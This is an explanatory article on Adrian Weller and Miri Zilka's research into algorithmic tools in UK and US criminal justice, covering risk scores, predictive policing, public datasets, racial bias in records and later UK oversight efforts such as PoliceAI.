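# Adrian Weller's research on algorithmic tools in criminal justice

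## The papers and the criminal justice system they study

Adrian Weller is a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge. In 2022 and 2023 Weller, Miri Zilka and several colleagues published four papers about the software that police forces, courts and prisons use to store data on crime, analyse it, and predict where crime will happen or who will commit it. They use the term "algorithmic tools" for this software and for fixed scoring procedures on paper, such as a checklist that turns an officer's answers into a risk level. One paper surveys the tools in use in the UK, and another surveys the public data on criminal justice in the US. The other two are statistical studies of how unevenly American police enforce the law across racial groups and how this affects risk scores.

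Earlier research had mostly examined one tool at a time, especially COMPAS, an American program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Weller and Zilka's group began with the system in which the tools are used. A score that a judge reads depends on past arrests, which depend on where police patrolled and whom they stopped, and another tool may have guided the patrols.

### The authors and the four papers

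Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The publications listed on Weller's home page, *Adrian Weller*, are mostly about machine learning methods. A small share concern criminal justice, dating back at least to a 2018 paper on how people judge the fairness of criminal risk prediction.

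Zilka is first or joint first author of all four papers. According to the University of Cambridge's profile, Zilka earned a doctorate in analytical science at Warwick and held a fellowship at the University of Sussex before moving to Cambridge, and is now Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning there. On a personal page, Zilka gives three reasons for choosing fields such as criminal justice and social care: predictions there can change the course of a life, the people concerned cannot opt out, and protective laws such as the GDPR, Europe's general data protection regulation, do not apply.

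Their co-authors at the time were Holli Sargeant and Jiri Hron at Cambridge, Bradley Butcher and Chris Robinson at Sussex, Carolyn Ashurst at the Alan Turing Institute, and Riccardo Fogliato at Carnegie Mellon University.

The first two papers appeared in August 2022 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) describes which tools the UK's police, courts and prisons use and who can check them. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) examines whether differences in how black and white Americans use and buy marijuana can explain the racial make-up of the offenders in police records. *A Survey and Datasheet Repository of Publicly Available US Criminal Justice Datasets* (Zilka, Butcher and Weller, 2022),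 which appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, describes which public datasets exist and what a researcher can sensibly do with each. The last paper, *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the 2023 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It examines how far unequal arrest rates distort risk assessment instruments, which score how likely a person is to reoffend, be rearrested or miss a court date.

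### Three categories of tool

In the UK case study, Zilka and colleagues sort tools by what they do with data. Data infrastructure tools record, store or organise it, and can include basic search or filtering. One example is Niche RMS, which several English forces use to log crimes. Data analysis tools provide dashboards, maps and statistics that inform staff, without machine learning, prediction or automatic risk scores. West Midlands Police, for instance, reported using MapInfo, which plots where past crimes occurred.

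The remaining category, risk prediction, estimates future events from past data. Some tools predict where and when crime will occur, which is usually called predictive policing. For example, iHotSpot, developed for London's Metropolitan Police, forecasts each day's crime hotspots. Other tools make predictions about individuals, such as the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, which the probation service in England and Wales uses. It takes a short list of fixed facts, such as age, gender and criminal history, and estimates the chance of proven reoffending within one and two years.

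A map of last month's burglaries is therefore data analysis and a map of next week's is risk prediction, although an inspector deciding where to send a patrol may use both in the same way. The categories describe what a program computes, so they are a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The paper warns that careless use of a hotspot map can lead to over-policing even though the map predicts nothing.

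The case study leaves out facial recognition, gait and speaker identification, number plate recognition, lip-reading, gunshot detection and social media monitoring. Its authors think their broad principles apply to these technologies too, but they do not discuss the particular problems of any of them. The omission keeps the subject manageable but excludes some of the most disputed police technology in Britain. The authors nevertheless rely on a ruling about facial recognition, *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), for the duty of police to check software for bias.

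### One case, from offence to parole

The papers treat criminal justice as a funnel. All offending enters at the top, some cases drop out at each stage, and only a few end in prison. An invented case in England shows who makes which decisions at each stage.

Suppose Tom, who is 22, breaks into a house in Leeds and takes a laptop. Police managers have already decided where to send that evening's patrols, perhaps using a hotspot map or a street-by-street burglary forecast. The case goes further only if a victim or witness chooses to report the burglary or a police officer discovers it, for example by deciding to stop Tom in the street and finding the laptop. Otherwise, no database will have a record of it.

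Suppose the householder reports the burglary to the police. Staff log the incident in a dispatch system and, because it is a crime, the force also enters it in its record system. Both systems are data infrastructure. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sets national standards for recording crimes, but Zilka and colleagues found no such standards for the additional data that each force may collect. The force must then decide whether to investigate the burglary. Kent Police have used a scoring tool to estimate the chance that an investigation would succeed in minor assault and public order cases, and a force could in principle score burglaries the same way.

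A fingerprint on the window frame matches Tom's in a national database, and an officer arrests him. Some forces also calculate scores for people they already know, to guide decisions about whom to watch or help. Either the police, with advice from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), or more commonly a CPS prosecutor decides whether to charge Tom. When the case study appeared, prosecutors made this decision without algorithms, but Durham's police force had a risk tool that helped to select people for a four-month programme in place of prosecution.

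Every criminal case in England and Wales starts in a magistrates' court, where magistrates decide whether the defendant waits for trial in custody or at liberty. In the US a judge or magistrate makes the same decision, but Zilka and colleagues report that most states commonly use risk assessment instruments to aid decisions before trial and at sentencing. The usual scores cover the chance that a defendant will miss court, the chance of any new arrest within a set period, and the chance of an arrest for violence. A US judge may also set bail as a sum of money, which the defendant must raise to go free.

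The verdict comes next. Magistrates hear about 95 per cent of offences, while serious ones go to the Crown Court, where a jury decides on guilt. Burglary of Tom's kind can go to either, and a defendant can at present insist on a jury. Defendants may lose that right. In October 2026 the Ministry of Justice, in *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), dropped a plan for more trials by judge alone but kept a bill before Parliament that would let magistrates impose longer sentences and give the courts the final say over where a case is heard. The ministry wants to reduce a Crown Court backlog of nearly 81,000 cases, and one of its ministers named using AI to schedule hearings as one possible way to do so. None of the tools in the UK case study is used to assess guilt. The software used at this stage moves the case file between the prosecution and the courts.

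If the court convicts Tom, a magistrate or judge sentences him. Before doing so, the court can ask a probation officer to interview him and write a report. The report includes a score for reoffending in general, a score for serious reoffending, and a screening for the risk of serious harm. This is the closest that risk prediction comes to an English courtroom. The judge reads these results as part of the officer's report and is free to give them little weight. The judge has less freedom over the range of sentences, because courts in England and Wales must follow the sentencing guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. Some US guidelines, including the federal ones, are only advisory.

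In prison, staff assign Tom a security category. A digital tool proposes an initial one, which they can change. If his sentence is a year or more, he also has a full assessment of his risks and needs, which produces more scores. If his sentence allows parole, a parole board may later release him early. American boards also use risk instruments in these decisions, and they may reconsider parole at intervals for people serving long sentences.

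The two countries differ in scale and openness as well as in procedure. England and Wales have 43 police forces. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own systems, which the case study leaves out despite the "UK" in its title. The FBI, in its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), counted 19,558 agencies enrolled in its national data collection, of which 17,075 submitted figures for that year. Yet outsiders can study the American system more easily. Criminal charges are not private information in the US, as Zilka and colleagues point out in the dataset survey, whereas comparable British data are often not public. This explains why the researchers, who were mostly based in Britain, described British tools but took their measurements from American records.

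### Why police records are not a count of crime

Tom's burglary entered the records because a householder called the police, but many victims don't call. The Bureau of Justice Statistics uses the National Crime Victimization Survey to ask a large sample of Americans about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. According to its *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, victims or others reported almost half of violent incidents to the police, including 73 per cent of robberies, 69 per cent of aggravated assaults, 40 per cent of simple assaults, and 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. At these rates, if a town had as many sexual assaults as robberies, the police would hear of about three robberies for every sexual assault.

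Britain has a similar survey. The Office for National Statistics used it to estimate in *Crime in England and Wales* that people and households experienced 9.7 million incidents in the year to June 2026, 4.5 million of them fraud. But surveys of victims also have gaps. The office notes that this one excludes homicide, crimes against businesses or people who do not live in households, and "victimless" offences such as drug possession. The office therefore publishes the survey alongside police records.

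Drug offences are the hardest case, because a sale or a joint in the park usually gives nobody a reason to call the police. The police discover almost all the drug offences they know about themselves, and Butcher and colleagues stress that these are a small fraction of the offences committed. They also note that, while one burglary is one offence, it is not obvious how many offences a man commits by carrying the same bag of marijuana for a week.

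Police record some kinds of crime, and crimes by some kinds of people, more completely than others, so their records are not a representative sample of offending. In the dataset survey, Zilka and colleagues cite research showing that the chance of an offence becoming known can vary with the offender's sex, race and age, and they note that the type, place and time of the offence affect whether an arrest follows. The records also contain errors because police sometimes arrest, and courts sometimes convict, innocent people.

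### What the authors hope for and what worries them

Zilka and colleagues name efficiency and consistency as the main benefits of algorithmic tools. A program can search more records in a second than an officer can in a week, and it gives two people with the same recorded history the same score, whereas two magistrates might judge them differently. The risk score study adds that, according to some research, statistical predictions are more accurate than those of experts who have the same information. But experts can have more information. A probation officer who has talked to someone for an hour knows things that no score takes in, and Zilka and colleagues list a lack of "contextual understanding or common-sense reasoning" among the drawbacks of these systems. Consistency also means that when a tool is wrong about one person, it makes the same error about everyone with the same recorded history.

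Biased data is the first of the two main concerns in these papers. Suppose two streets have equal amounts of drug dealing, but the police have patrolled one more heavily. That street will have more recorded offences. A predictive policing program that learns from these records will send more officers there, the officers will discover more dealing, and the street will have even more recorded offences the next year. This feedback loop needs no prejudice to continue once it has begun. Tools that score people have a related problem, because their developers train and test them on arrests. Such a tool can predict quite accurately who will be arrested again and still mislead a court that wants to know who will offend again.

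The other worry is opacity. Often the public cannot find out that a tool exists. The authors knew of no complete list of the tools in British criminal justice, so they compiled theirs from government websites, news reports, answers to freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. Even when a tool is known, a private supplier may refuse to explain how it works, or a machine learning model may have learned rules that people cannot easily follow. Either way, a person has little to go on when challenging a decision that the tool informed. Risk scores need not be opaque, though. For the FAccT study, Zilka and colleagues estimated four of them, one British and three American, from public descriptions of how they work.

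The two worries get worse in combination because earlier stages of the pipeline affect later ones. A score in a pre-sentence report may take account of earlier arrests. Zilka and colleagues observe that even a well-designed score of this kind can rest on the hidden assumption that a person's chance of arrest does not depend on the neighbourhood where they live. Suppose the police in Leeds adopt an unreliable forecasting program and, as a result, send extra patrols to Tom's estate. His neighbours are arrested more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way, and their scores in court go up. The scoring tool has not changed, and a probation officer who reads the result has no particular reason to know that the patrols changed.

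## UK tools and who checks them

In the invented Leeds case, a police force adopted an unreliable forecasting program, and little would have stopped it. When Zilka and colleagues published their UK case study in 2022, a force could introduce a new tool without piloting it first. Many forces did try tools and later abandon them, but they seldom published what they had learned.

### How the authors found the tools

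Zilka and colleagues relied on public sources and conversations with police officers, so their case study covers only what outsiders could find. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that police forces alone use many more tools. They believe their examples are representative, but they had no full list to compare them with, and a tool that a force built with a university is easier to find than one it bought quietly. Some of the information was also old, such as the 2016 reply that was their evidence that West Midlands Police used MapInfo. All the tools had been used at some time, but Zilka and colleagues warn that some may no longer have been in use.

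The table shows six of the tools as the authors described them in 2022.

| Tool | User | Input | Output | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iHotSpot | Metropolitan Police | Times and places of past crimes | Daily forecast of crime hotspots | Where to send patrols |
| Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) | Kent Police | Answers to eight questions about the case | Advice to investigate, close the case pending new evidence, or ask a supervisor | Whether to investigate a minor assault or public order offence |
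| Gangs Violence Matrix | Metropolitan Police | Data on suspected gang members | Red, amber or green for the harm a person may do, and again for the harm they may suffer | Whom to watch or protect |
| Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) | Durham Constabulary | Past offending and other facts about the person | Risk level | Whether to offer a four-month programme in place of prosecution |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), part of the wider assessment system OASys | Prison and probation staff | Age, gender, criminal history | Chance of proven reoffending within one and two years | Sentencing, through the pre-sentence report |
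| Digital Categorisation Service | Prison staff | Information on the prisoner, including intelligence reports | Suggested security category | How secure a prison the person needs |

There was little public information about some of these tools. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the gang scores were automated, but Zilka and colleagues found no further details of how they worked. People on the matrix could hardly have found out why they were scored red rather than amber.

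According to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), a team from six universities, including Cambridge, found 70 tools in criminal justice in England and Wales, of which 27 were live and about 34 were on trial. That is many more than Zilka and colleagues listed, but the 70 include facial recognition, which they left out, and software that drafts witness statements, so the difference does not measure growth in the number of tools.

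### Seven principles and a prison tool

Zilka and colleagues set out seven principles for trustworthy tools, many of them familiar from earlier guidance. A tool should be fit for purpose, meaning it has a specific, measurable goal and achieves it in actual use. The other principles are data quality, fairness, transparency and accountability, privacy, robustness (a small change in the input should not cause a large and unexpected change in the result) and contestability (an affected person can challenge a decision). They don't apply all seven principles to any one tool, but they return several times to the prison categorisation tool, which is a good test of the principles.

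Suppose Tom, the burglar from Leeds, arrives in prison, and an informant has told staff that he supplies drugs. The program highlights this intelligence as a risk and suggests a higher security category than his burglary alone would justify. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, welcomed the prospect of such a tool applying the criteria more consistently. The prison service can measure consistency, but if the informant lied, the tool will consistently misjudge everyone who is the subject of a similar lie. Zilka and colleagues could not establish what quality controls the prison service applied to the intelligence. They argue elsewhere that nobody should treat intelligence reports as equal to proven offences.

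Staff can change the suggested category, so a person remains accountable for the decision. But to have a good reason to reject the suggestion, the officer would need to know whether the informant's story was true, and cannot easily find out. Tom is in a worse position than the officer. A fair process would give him an internal review and, if that failed, a route to the courts, but he cannot rebut a report he has not seen. The Prison Reform Trust feared that unreliable intelligence about Muslim men and men from ethnic minorities would affect their first category and then the rest of their time in custody.

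In a pilot study, prisoners from ethnic minorities were over-represented in the higher-risk categories, and the tool appeared neither to increase nor to reduce this disproportion. Zilka and colleagues point out that this does not show that the tool is unbiased. For example, if staff had previously put 30 of every 100 minority prisoners and 20 of every 100 white prisoners in a high category, and half of that gap came from prejudice, a tool that reproduced the same figures would pass a test for added disproportion while preserving the effect of the prejudice.

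The paper discusses privacy and robustness less in this case, although both matter. The prison service planned an algorithm that would draw on data from a prisoner's whole journey through the system, which would increase how much sensitive information agencies share. A simple robustness test would be to delete one entry, such as the informant's report, and see whether Tom's category changed. If it did, staff would at least know which piece of intelligence to verify.

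### Why leaving out ethnicity does not remove bias

Avon and Somerset Police gave offenders a score from 0 to 100 that combined the chance of reoffending with the harm it might cause. The force stressed that its tools did not use ethnicity as an input. Zilka and colleagues respond that leaving out ethnicity does not guarantee an unbiased tool and can make outcomes more unequal. They cite *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment*, which Joshua Simons, Sophia Adams Bhatti and Weller published in 2021.

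One reason is that other inputs can stand in for ethnicity, as a postcode can in a segregated city. Another reason is that the same record can mean different things for different people. Suppose the police make an arrest for one in five offences by members of one group but only one in ten by members of another. Two arrests then suggest about ten offences by a person in the first group and about twenty by a person in the second. A program that estimates offending could correct for this if it had data on group membership. Without that data, it has to treat the two people alike, which is unfair to the person in the more heavily policed group.

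A program trained to predict arrests might use data on ethnicity to raise the scores of the more heavily policed group. But a police force still needs the data for testing, since it cannot compare a tool's errors across ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. British stop and search records are useful for this because they show whether people stated their own ethnicity or the officer assumed it. The police prefer the person's own answer.

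### Who is supposed to do the checking

Zilka and colleagues worked out from official statements who is expected to check a tool. The practitioner who uses it should question a result that looks wrong. Local managers should make sure it suits its purpose, works as expected and is free of bias. In some forces, an ethics committee of volunteers also examines it before officers use it. Their central argument is that often none of these people has the data access, skill, time and resources to do the job.

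Zilka and colleagues report that, under the rules in force in 2022, the police could not rely entirely on automated predictions of risk, so somebody had to exercise judgement. Yet officers and prison staff usually do not choose their tools, and it is hard to hold them responsible for errors they could not detect. The prison service assigned checks for bias to a manager appointed by each governor. That manager must collect data on ethnicity and other protected characteristics and correct any disproportionate effect. Zilka and colleagues doubt that local managers are equipped to do this, and a single prison may hold too few people from some groups to reveal a pattern of bias.

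Ethics committees have more distance from the tool, and they usually publish their minutes. One in the West Midlands raised concerns about possible bias in a data system the police force had set up with the consultancy Accenture. However, the committees can only advise, and forces often consult them after spending a lot of time and money on a project. Members may then feel pressure to approve it or look for a late fix.

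The authors based this argument on their reading of documents and did not observe officers or committees at work. Later research supports what they wrote about practitioners. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the team led by Northumbria University interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers and vendors, among others, and found that human review often exists in name only. They added that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy, and so miss its rare mistakes. Mistakes from general-purpose software can also get through. In 2026 the chief of West Midlands Police apologised to MPs for incorrect evidence about a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv football fans, and attributed the error to the use of Microsoft Copilot, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026).

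### The Bridges ruling and commercial secrecy

The law requires police forces to check their software for bias even when checking is hard. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the police must satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that such software "does not have an unacceptable bias on the grounds of race or sex". This obligation comes from the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, and a force cannot delegate it to the company that sold the software.

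Vendors make the duty harder to carry out. The Metropolitan Police complained that some were reluctant to share enough information, citing commercial confidentiality. Zilka and colleagues read the ruling to mean that a vendor's secrecy does not excuse a force from the duty. A force can learn something about a program without seeing its code by running it on old cases and comparing its errors for different groups, but this takes skilled staff and a contract that permits the test. Zilka and colleagues were not sure that individual forces had the resources. The issue is still relevant because 52 per cent of the tools in the 2026 mapping came from commercial vendors.

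### Two proposals and the official reply

The paper ends with two proposals. The first is a clear governance structure that identifies an appropriate body able to help agencies choose or build trustworthy tools, and that ensures proper testing and due diligence before deployment. The second is to publish test and evaluation results unless security prohibits it, and to allow independent scrutiny wherever possible, for example by academic-led teams. The paper does not specify what powers the body should have or what should happen to a force that ignores it.

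The Home Office had already told a parliamentary committee that it strongly disagreed with claims that the police deployed technology without proper evaluation or unlawfully left sensitive decisions to machines. Zilka and colleagues reply that they could not tell what these evaluations were or who ensured they happened. Their evidence does not refute the Home Office, since a force can evaluate a tool thoroughly without sharing the results. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police both dropped PredPol, an American predictive policing program, and may have had good evidence for doing so. But if they did, other forces and the public had little chance to learn from it. That is a reason for the second proposal even if the Home Office was right.

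The Metropolitan Police argued against declaring any technology "off limits", because criminals and businesses would keep using it even if the police could not. That is an argument against bans, which neither proposal would impose. But testing takes time, and an officer with an urgent case could fairly say that delay harms people too. The force's view on the need for help was close to the authors'. It wanted support from experts inside and outside government and favoured a code of practice for decisions about new technology.

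### From the Lords report to the White Paper

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reached similar conclusions in *Technology Rules?* (2022), which Zilka and colleagues discuss and welcome. The committee recommended legislation to set clear principles and standards, a proper governance structure, an independent body to support those who design and deploy the tools, and stronger local ethics committees. It also said that humans should always make the final decision. Their agreement counts for less because much of what the paper reports about official views comes from written evidence to the same committee.

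Four years later, the legal framework was still mostly general law. The government's factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) names the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act 2018 as laws the police must follow. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a specific legal framework, but one for facial recognition, biometrics and similar technologies. Local scrutiny has continued in places. In *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*, Elworthy (November 2026) reported on a new group of independent experts.

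Police forces have been slow to become more transparent about their algorithmic tools. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing what their tools do and how they use them. All 43 police forces in England and Wales signed up to it in 2023. Around the start of December 2026, Anna Cardoso of the civil liberties group Liberty told a London Assembly committee that adoption was very low, according to the Enfield Dispatch. The article gives no figure, and Liberty campaigns on the issue, but the forces could easily disprove the claim by publishing their records.

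According to UK Parliament's *Technology in policing*, the government's Police Reform White Paper of January 2026 said that forces were "radically under-utilising" technology and data. The White Paper promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation, part of it for a national centre that would spread the tools and test them.

### PoliceAI and its register

That centre, PoliceAI, opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, hosts it. An AI Lab is to test commercial and open-source models, adjust them for British policing and give forces a safe environment to try them on data before deployment. There will also be independent tests for accuracy and bias, according to the launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. PoliceAI therefore resembles the helpful body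 in Zilka and colleagues' first proposal, although neither the announcement nor the factsheet mentions their paper.

PoliceAI falls short of the proposal in enforcement. Chief officers still decide whether to use a tool, and the government factsheet states that PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements about that decision. The factsheet describes no power to stop a force from using a program that has failed a test or never been tested. PoliceAI must also both speed up the adoption of AI and judge whether the products are good enough, which is an awkward combination. Its director answers to the College and through it to the Home Secretary, whose department sets PoliceAI's yearly objectives.

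A program that does well in central testing at a national laboratory may do badly in a force that records crime differently, so Zilka and colleagues want evidence of performance in actual use. PoliceAI covers only the police, which excludes two of the six tools in the table, OGRS and the prison categorisation tool. Its priorities for the first year are mostly software that sorts evidence, prepares case files or analyses video, rather than scores that predict who will offend.

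A planned public register will cover part of the second proposal. The government says the register will show what each AI tool does, why the police use it, its risks, how the force reduces them, and what steps were taken to ensure the tool was reliable before use. This may not include the test results, which the authors wanted published. The government also expects disclosure to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which can protect commercial interests as well as security. Vendors could therefore still keep some information secret, although the register is meant to reduce such secrecy. The register's coverage may also depend on how AI is defined. The police's chief scientific adviser defines it as a machine that "learns, generalises, or infers meaning from input", which seems to exclude paper checklists and perhaps plain maps of past crime.

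The government promised a first version of the register by autumn 2026. In August, the College of Policing's *National innovation landscape* (2026) listed the register among PoliceAI's activities but gave no link to it. In early December there was still no sign of a published version, although one may have appeared without much notice. The government says it expects every chief constable to complete the register once it is available and will act if they do not, but has not said how.

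On 25 November 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into technology in policing. Its terms of reference, set out in *New inquiry* (2026), include what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence, as well as cost savings and the barriers to wider use. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

### Liberty's case for a regulator

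Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for mandatory independent testing before any AI system is used on communities, continued monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision would have a right to be told and to receive enough information to challenge it. An independent regulator would enforce these rules.

The main advantage of a regulator over both the 2022 proposals and PoliceAI is that somebody outside the police could stop a force from using a tool. Under the present arrangement, a chief constable can read a poor test result and carry on, and a person with a wrong score may never learn that the test took place. The main objection is that a regulator would take some decisions about local policing away from chief officers and the elected Police and Crime Commissioners to whom they answer, at least until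 the government abolishes those posts. Without enough specialists, it would also become another body that lacks the means to check these tools. Even with a good regulator, forces would keep some responsibility, because the Bridges ruling allows a force to rely on independent verification but still requires it to satisfy itself that the evidence covers the program it has bought and the people on whom it will use it.

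## The survey of US criminal justice datasets

Testing a risk score requires records of what later happened to the people who were scored. A police force has its own records, but outside researchers usually depend on public ones. For several years, many researchers studying fairness in machine learning relied on one file of about 10,000 records from Broward County, Florida, often without knowing much about how the records were produced. Zilka and colleagues wrote their survey to give these researchers more datasets to choose from and better information about them.

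### COMPAS and the dispute over it

Judges and parole officers use COMPAS, a tool developed by the company Northpointe that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained one county's COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them by name to jail, court and prison records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was racially biased.

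Northpointe and several researchers disputed this, arguing that a given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. Some critics also objected to ProPublica's choice of variables and its statistical model.

Both main claims can be true. Suppose a tool labels 50 of 100 people in one group high risk, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, police later arrest 60 per cent of the people with that label and 20 per cent of the others, so the label means the same thing in both groups. But of the 60 people in the first group who have no new arrest, 20 had the high-risk label, or one in three. In the second group it is 8 out of 72, or one in nine. A judge may care most about what the label means, while a defendant who would not have been arrested again has more reason to care about how often such people are labelled high risk.

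The data ProPublica published became a standard benchmark for comparing new methods, and its original article had more than 2,000 citations by 2022. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue that COMPAS and similar data are a poor choice for this purpose. The data show new arrests, not new offences. The two-year follow-up also counts arrests made after the original case closed, although courts use a pretrial score only to decide what happens before then. Nobody can observe whether someone kept in jail would have offended if free.

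A researcher who knows only the column names can also misread the outcome. Bao and colleagues object to papers that treat "granted bail" as the good result for a defendant, because many people who are granted bail cannot afford it and so stay in jail. They cite as an example a paper that Weller co-wrote in 2017.

Bao and colleagues blame the use of criminal justice data as a general-purpose benchmark partly on how machine learning conferences work. Reviewers expect a new method to beat older ones on the usual datasets, and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment. Bao and colleagues advise researchers to stop using the data this way and reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead. They also call for datasheets for criminal justice data, which Zilka, Butcher and Weller supplied a year later. Zilka and colleagues list new benchmarks based on real uses among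 the benefits of their survey, whereas Bao and colleagues question whether any benchmark for such a system can be both useful and ethical.

### Thirty datasets and fifteen datasheets

Zilka and colleagues searched the National Archive of Criminal Justice Data and added some popular datasets from elsewhere. They required the data to be public, tabular, from the US, and limited to records from after 2000, but some of the court records they included go back to the 1970s. They preferred data on individual people or events to totals, and they do not claim to have found every relevant dataset.

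The search produced 30 datasets. The researchers chose 15 for datasheets, favouring large, detailed and well-documented ones that together covered different parts of the pipeline, and left out any that required approval for access. The table describes six of the 15.

| Dataset | One record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) | One person's answers | Drug use, how people obtain marijuana, contact with police | Most other offending; anything about people in prison |
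| National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) | A crime described by its victim | Whether the victim told the police, and why | What happened in court |
| Pathways to Desistance | An interview with one of 1,354 young offenders | Offences they admit to, alongside their arrest records | Offending by people never found guilty of a serious offence |
| National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) | An incident recorded by police | Offence, time, type of place, people involved, any arrest | How police learned of it; whether a court convicted anyone |
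| NeuLaw | A criminal charge | Charge, defendant, outcome of the case | Anything about the victim; time served |
| Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project | A defendant charged in October 2017 | Criminal history, risk scores, new offences | Dates of earlier offences |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised the datasheet as a standard set of questions for any dataset. The questions cover why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others could use it for, how to obtain it, and who maintains it. Zilka and colleagues first filled in the original template for each dataset, then revised the questions to suit criminal justice and went through all the datasets again. For example, they replaced a question about whether the data were directly observable with "Was the information self-reported?" Another question is whether a person's race comes from their own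 description, an officer's impression or a later guess based on their name.

### What a user learns about NeuLaw

The NeuLaw datasheet is four pages long, whereas the official guide to a criminal justice dataset can run to hundreds. It lists 3.1 million records from Harris County, Texas (which includes Houston), 9.8 million from New York City and 5.7 million from Miami-Dade County, Florida. The dataset's creators obtained the records through freedom of information requests.

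Suppose a researcher wants to know whether judges punish repeat offenders more severely than first offenders. The datasheet shows that only the Harris County records have a number identifying each defendant. New York's have none and list only the most serious offence in each arrest. The researcher can therefore use the Harris County records, in which 44 per cent of the 1.2 million defendants have more than one offence. But these records cover only that county, so a man with three convictions in Dallas would look like a first offender in Harris County. The data also include the sentence but not the time served. If judges gave longer sentences while prisons released people earlier, the researcher would see only the longer sentences.

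Other answers cover details that are easy to miss in a spreadsheet. Seventeen-year-olds appear in the Harris County data but not in the other two places, which count them as juveniles. Sealed and expunged cases are missing. None of the three places recorded who was Hispanic, so the creators estimated it from surnames. This method misses a Hispanic man named Miller and may count a non-Hispanic woman who took the name Garcia when she married.

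The datasheets also have faults. The three NeuLaw totals add up to 18.6 million, but the paper gives a total of more than 22.5 million. In the version published with the paper, the NIBRS datasheet has placeholder Latin text where the account of data cleaning should be. These faults are a good reason to follow the paper's advice that researchers also consult the official documentation.

### What the data leave out

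Only three kinds of source in the survey include offences the police never saw: victims' reports, people's reports of their own drug use, and studies that follow the same people for years. In one such long-term study, Pathways to Desistance, researchers interviewed young offenders in Phoenix's Maricopa County and in Philadelphia over seven years, asked what crimes they had committed, and obtained their arrest records. These data are close to ideal for learning how often an offence leads to an arrest, but all the participants had been found guilty of a serious offence, so the study excludes people such as a teenager who shoplifts twice and stops.

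Among the datasets on later stages of the criminal justice process, only the Virginia data combine a full criminal history with later offending. State officials followed 22,986 adults until their cases ended or the end of 2018, whichever came first. The data include the components of two risk scores, so a researcher can recalculate each score and see what produced it. However, the criminal history consists of counts, so a researcher can learn that a woman had two earlier drug convictions but not whether they were a month or a decade apart. COMPAS also covers reoffending, but its criminal histories include only local charges.

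Zilka and colleagues found that researchers could not match individuals across any two of the datasets. Even within NIBRS, nothing shows whether the same person committed two burglaries. They would welcome links between datasets but recognise the difficulty and the risk to privacy. ProPublica could join several sets of records because it had people's names, and the resulting COMPAS dataset still includes them. Zilka and colleagues treat COMPAS as the only dataset that is not anonymous, although their datasheet for JUSTFAIR, a collection of federal sentences, notes that it also includes defendants' names.

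Some improvements to the datasets would not require identifying anyone. For example, the authors suggest recording why police made each stop. They cite research in which police were more likely to stop white drivers for speeding but more likely to stop black drivers to check their records. If a dataset omits the reason for each stop, these differences can partly cancel out in the total, which may make it look as if police treat both groups alike.

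### When Hispanic people become White

Some agencies that contribute to NIBRS record Hispanic people as White, and not all of them fill in the separate ethnicity field. This can distort comparisons between Black and White people and hide what happens to Hispanic people.

Suppose a town has 1,000 white, 1,000 black and 1,000 Hispanic residents, and in one year the police arrest 10 white, 30 black and 30 Hispanic residents. If the police record every Hispanic person as White, the file will list 40 white arrests. A researcher who divides these by the town's 1,000 white residents will conclude that the police arrest white people more often than black people. A researcher who divides by the 2,000 white and Hispanic residents together will get 20 arrests per thousand, and will conclude that the police arrest black people one and a half times as often as white people, when the true figure is three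 times. Neither researcher will see that the police also arrest Hispanic residents three times as often as white residents.

The error is hard to correct because recording practices vary between places. The officer, the victim or the accused may supply the person's ethnicity, and Zilka and colleagues found that the documentation is not always clear about which. Excluding agencies that never record anyone as Hispanic would help, but could also remove places with few Hispanic residents. The Virginia data also count Hispanic people as White.

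### Does publicity invite misuse?

Zilka and colleagues consider the objection that a list of convenient crime data could help people build bad tools. They distinguish deliberate misuse, such as training a harmful algorithm, from mistakes by researchers who ignore the context. They condemn deliberate misuse but reject keeping quiet about the data. They argue that informed work with the data can uncover bias in systems that seem harmless, and that openness will encourage a more rigorous debate that counteracts misuse.

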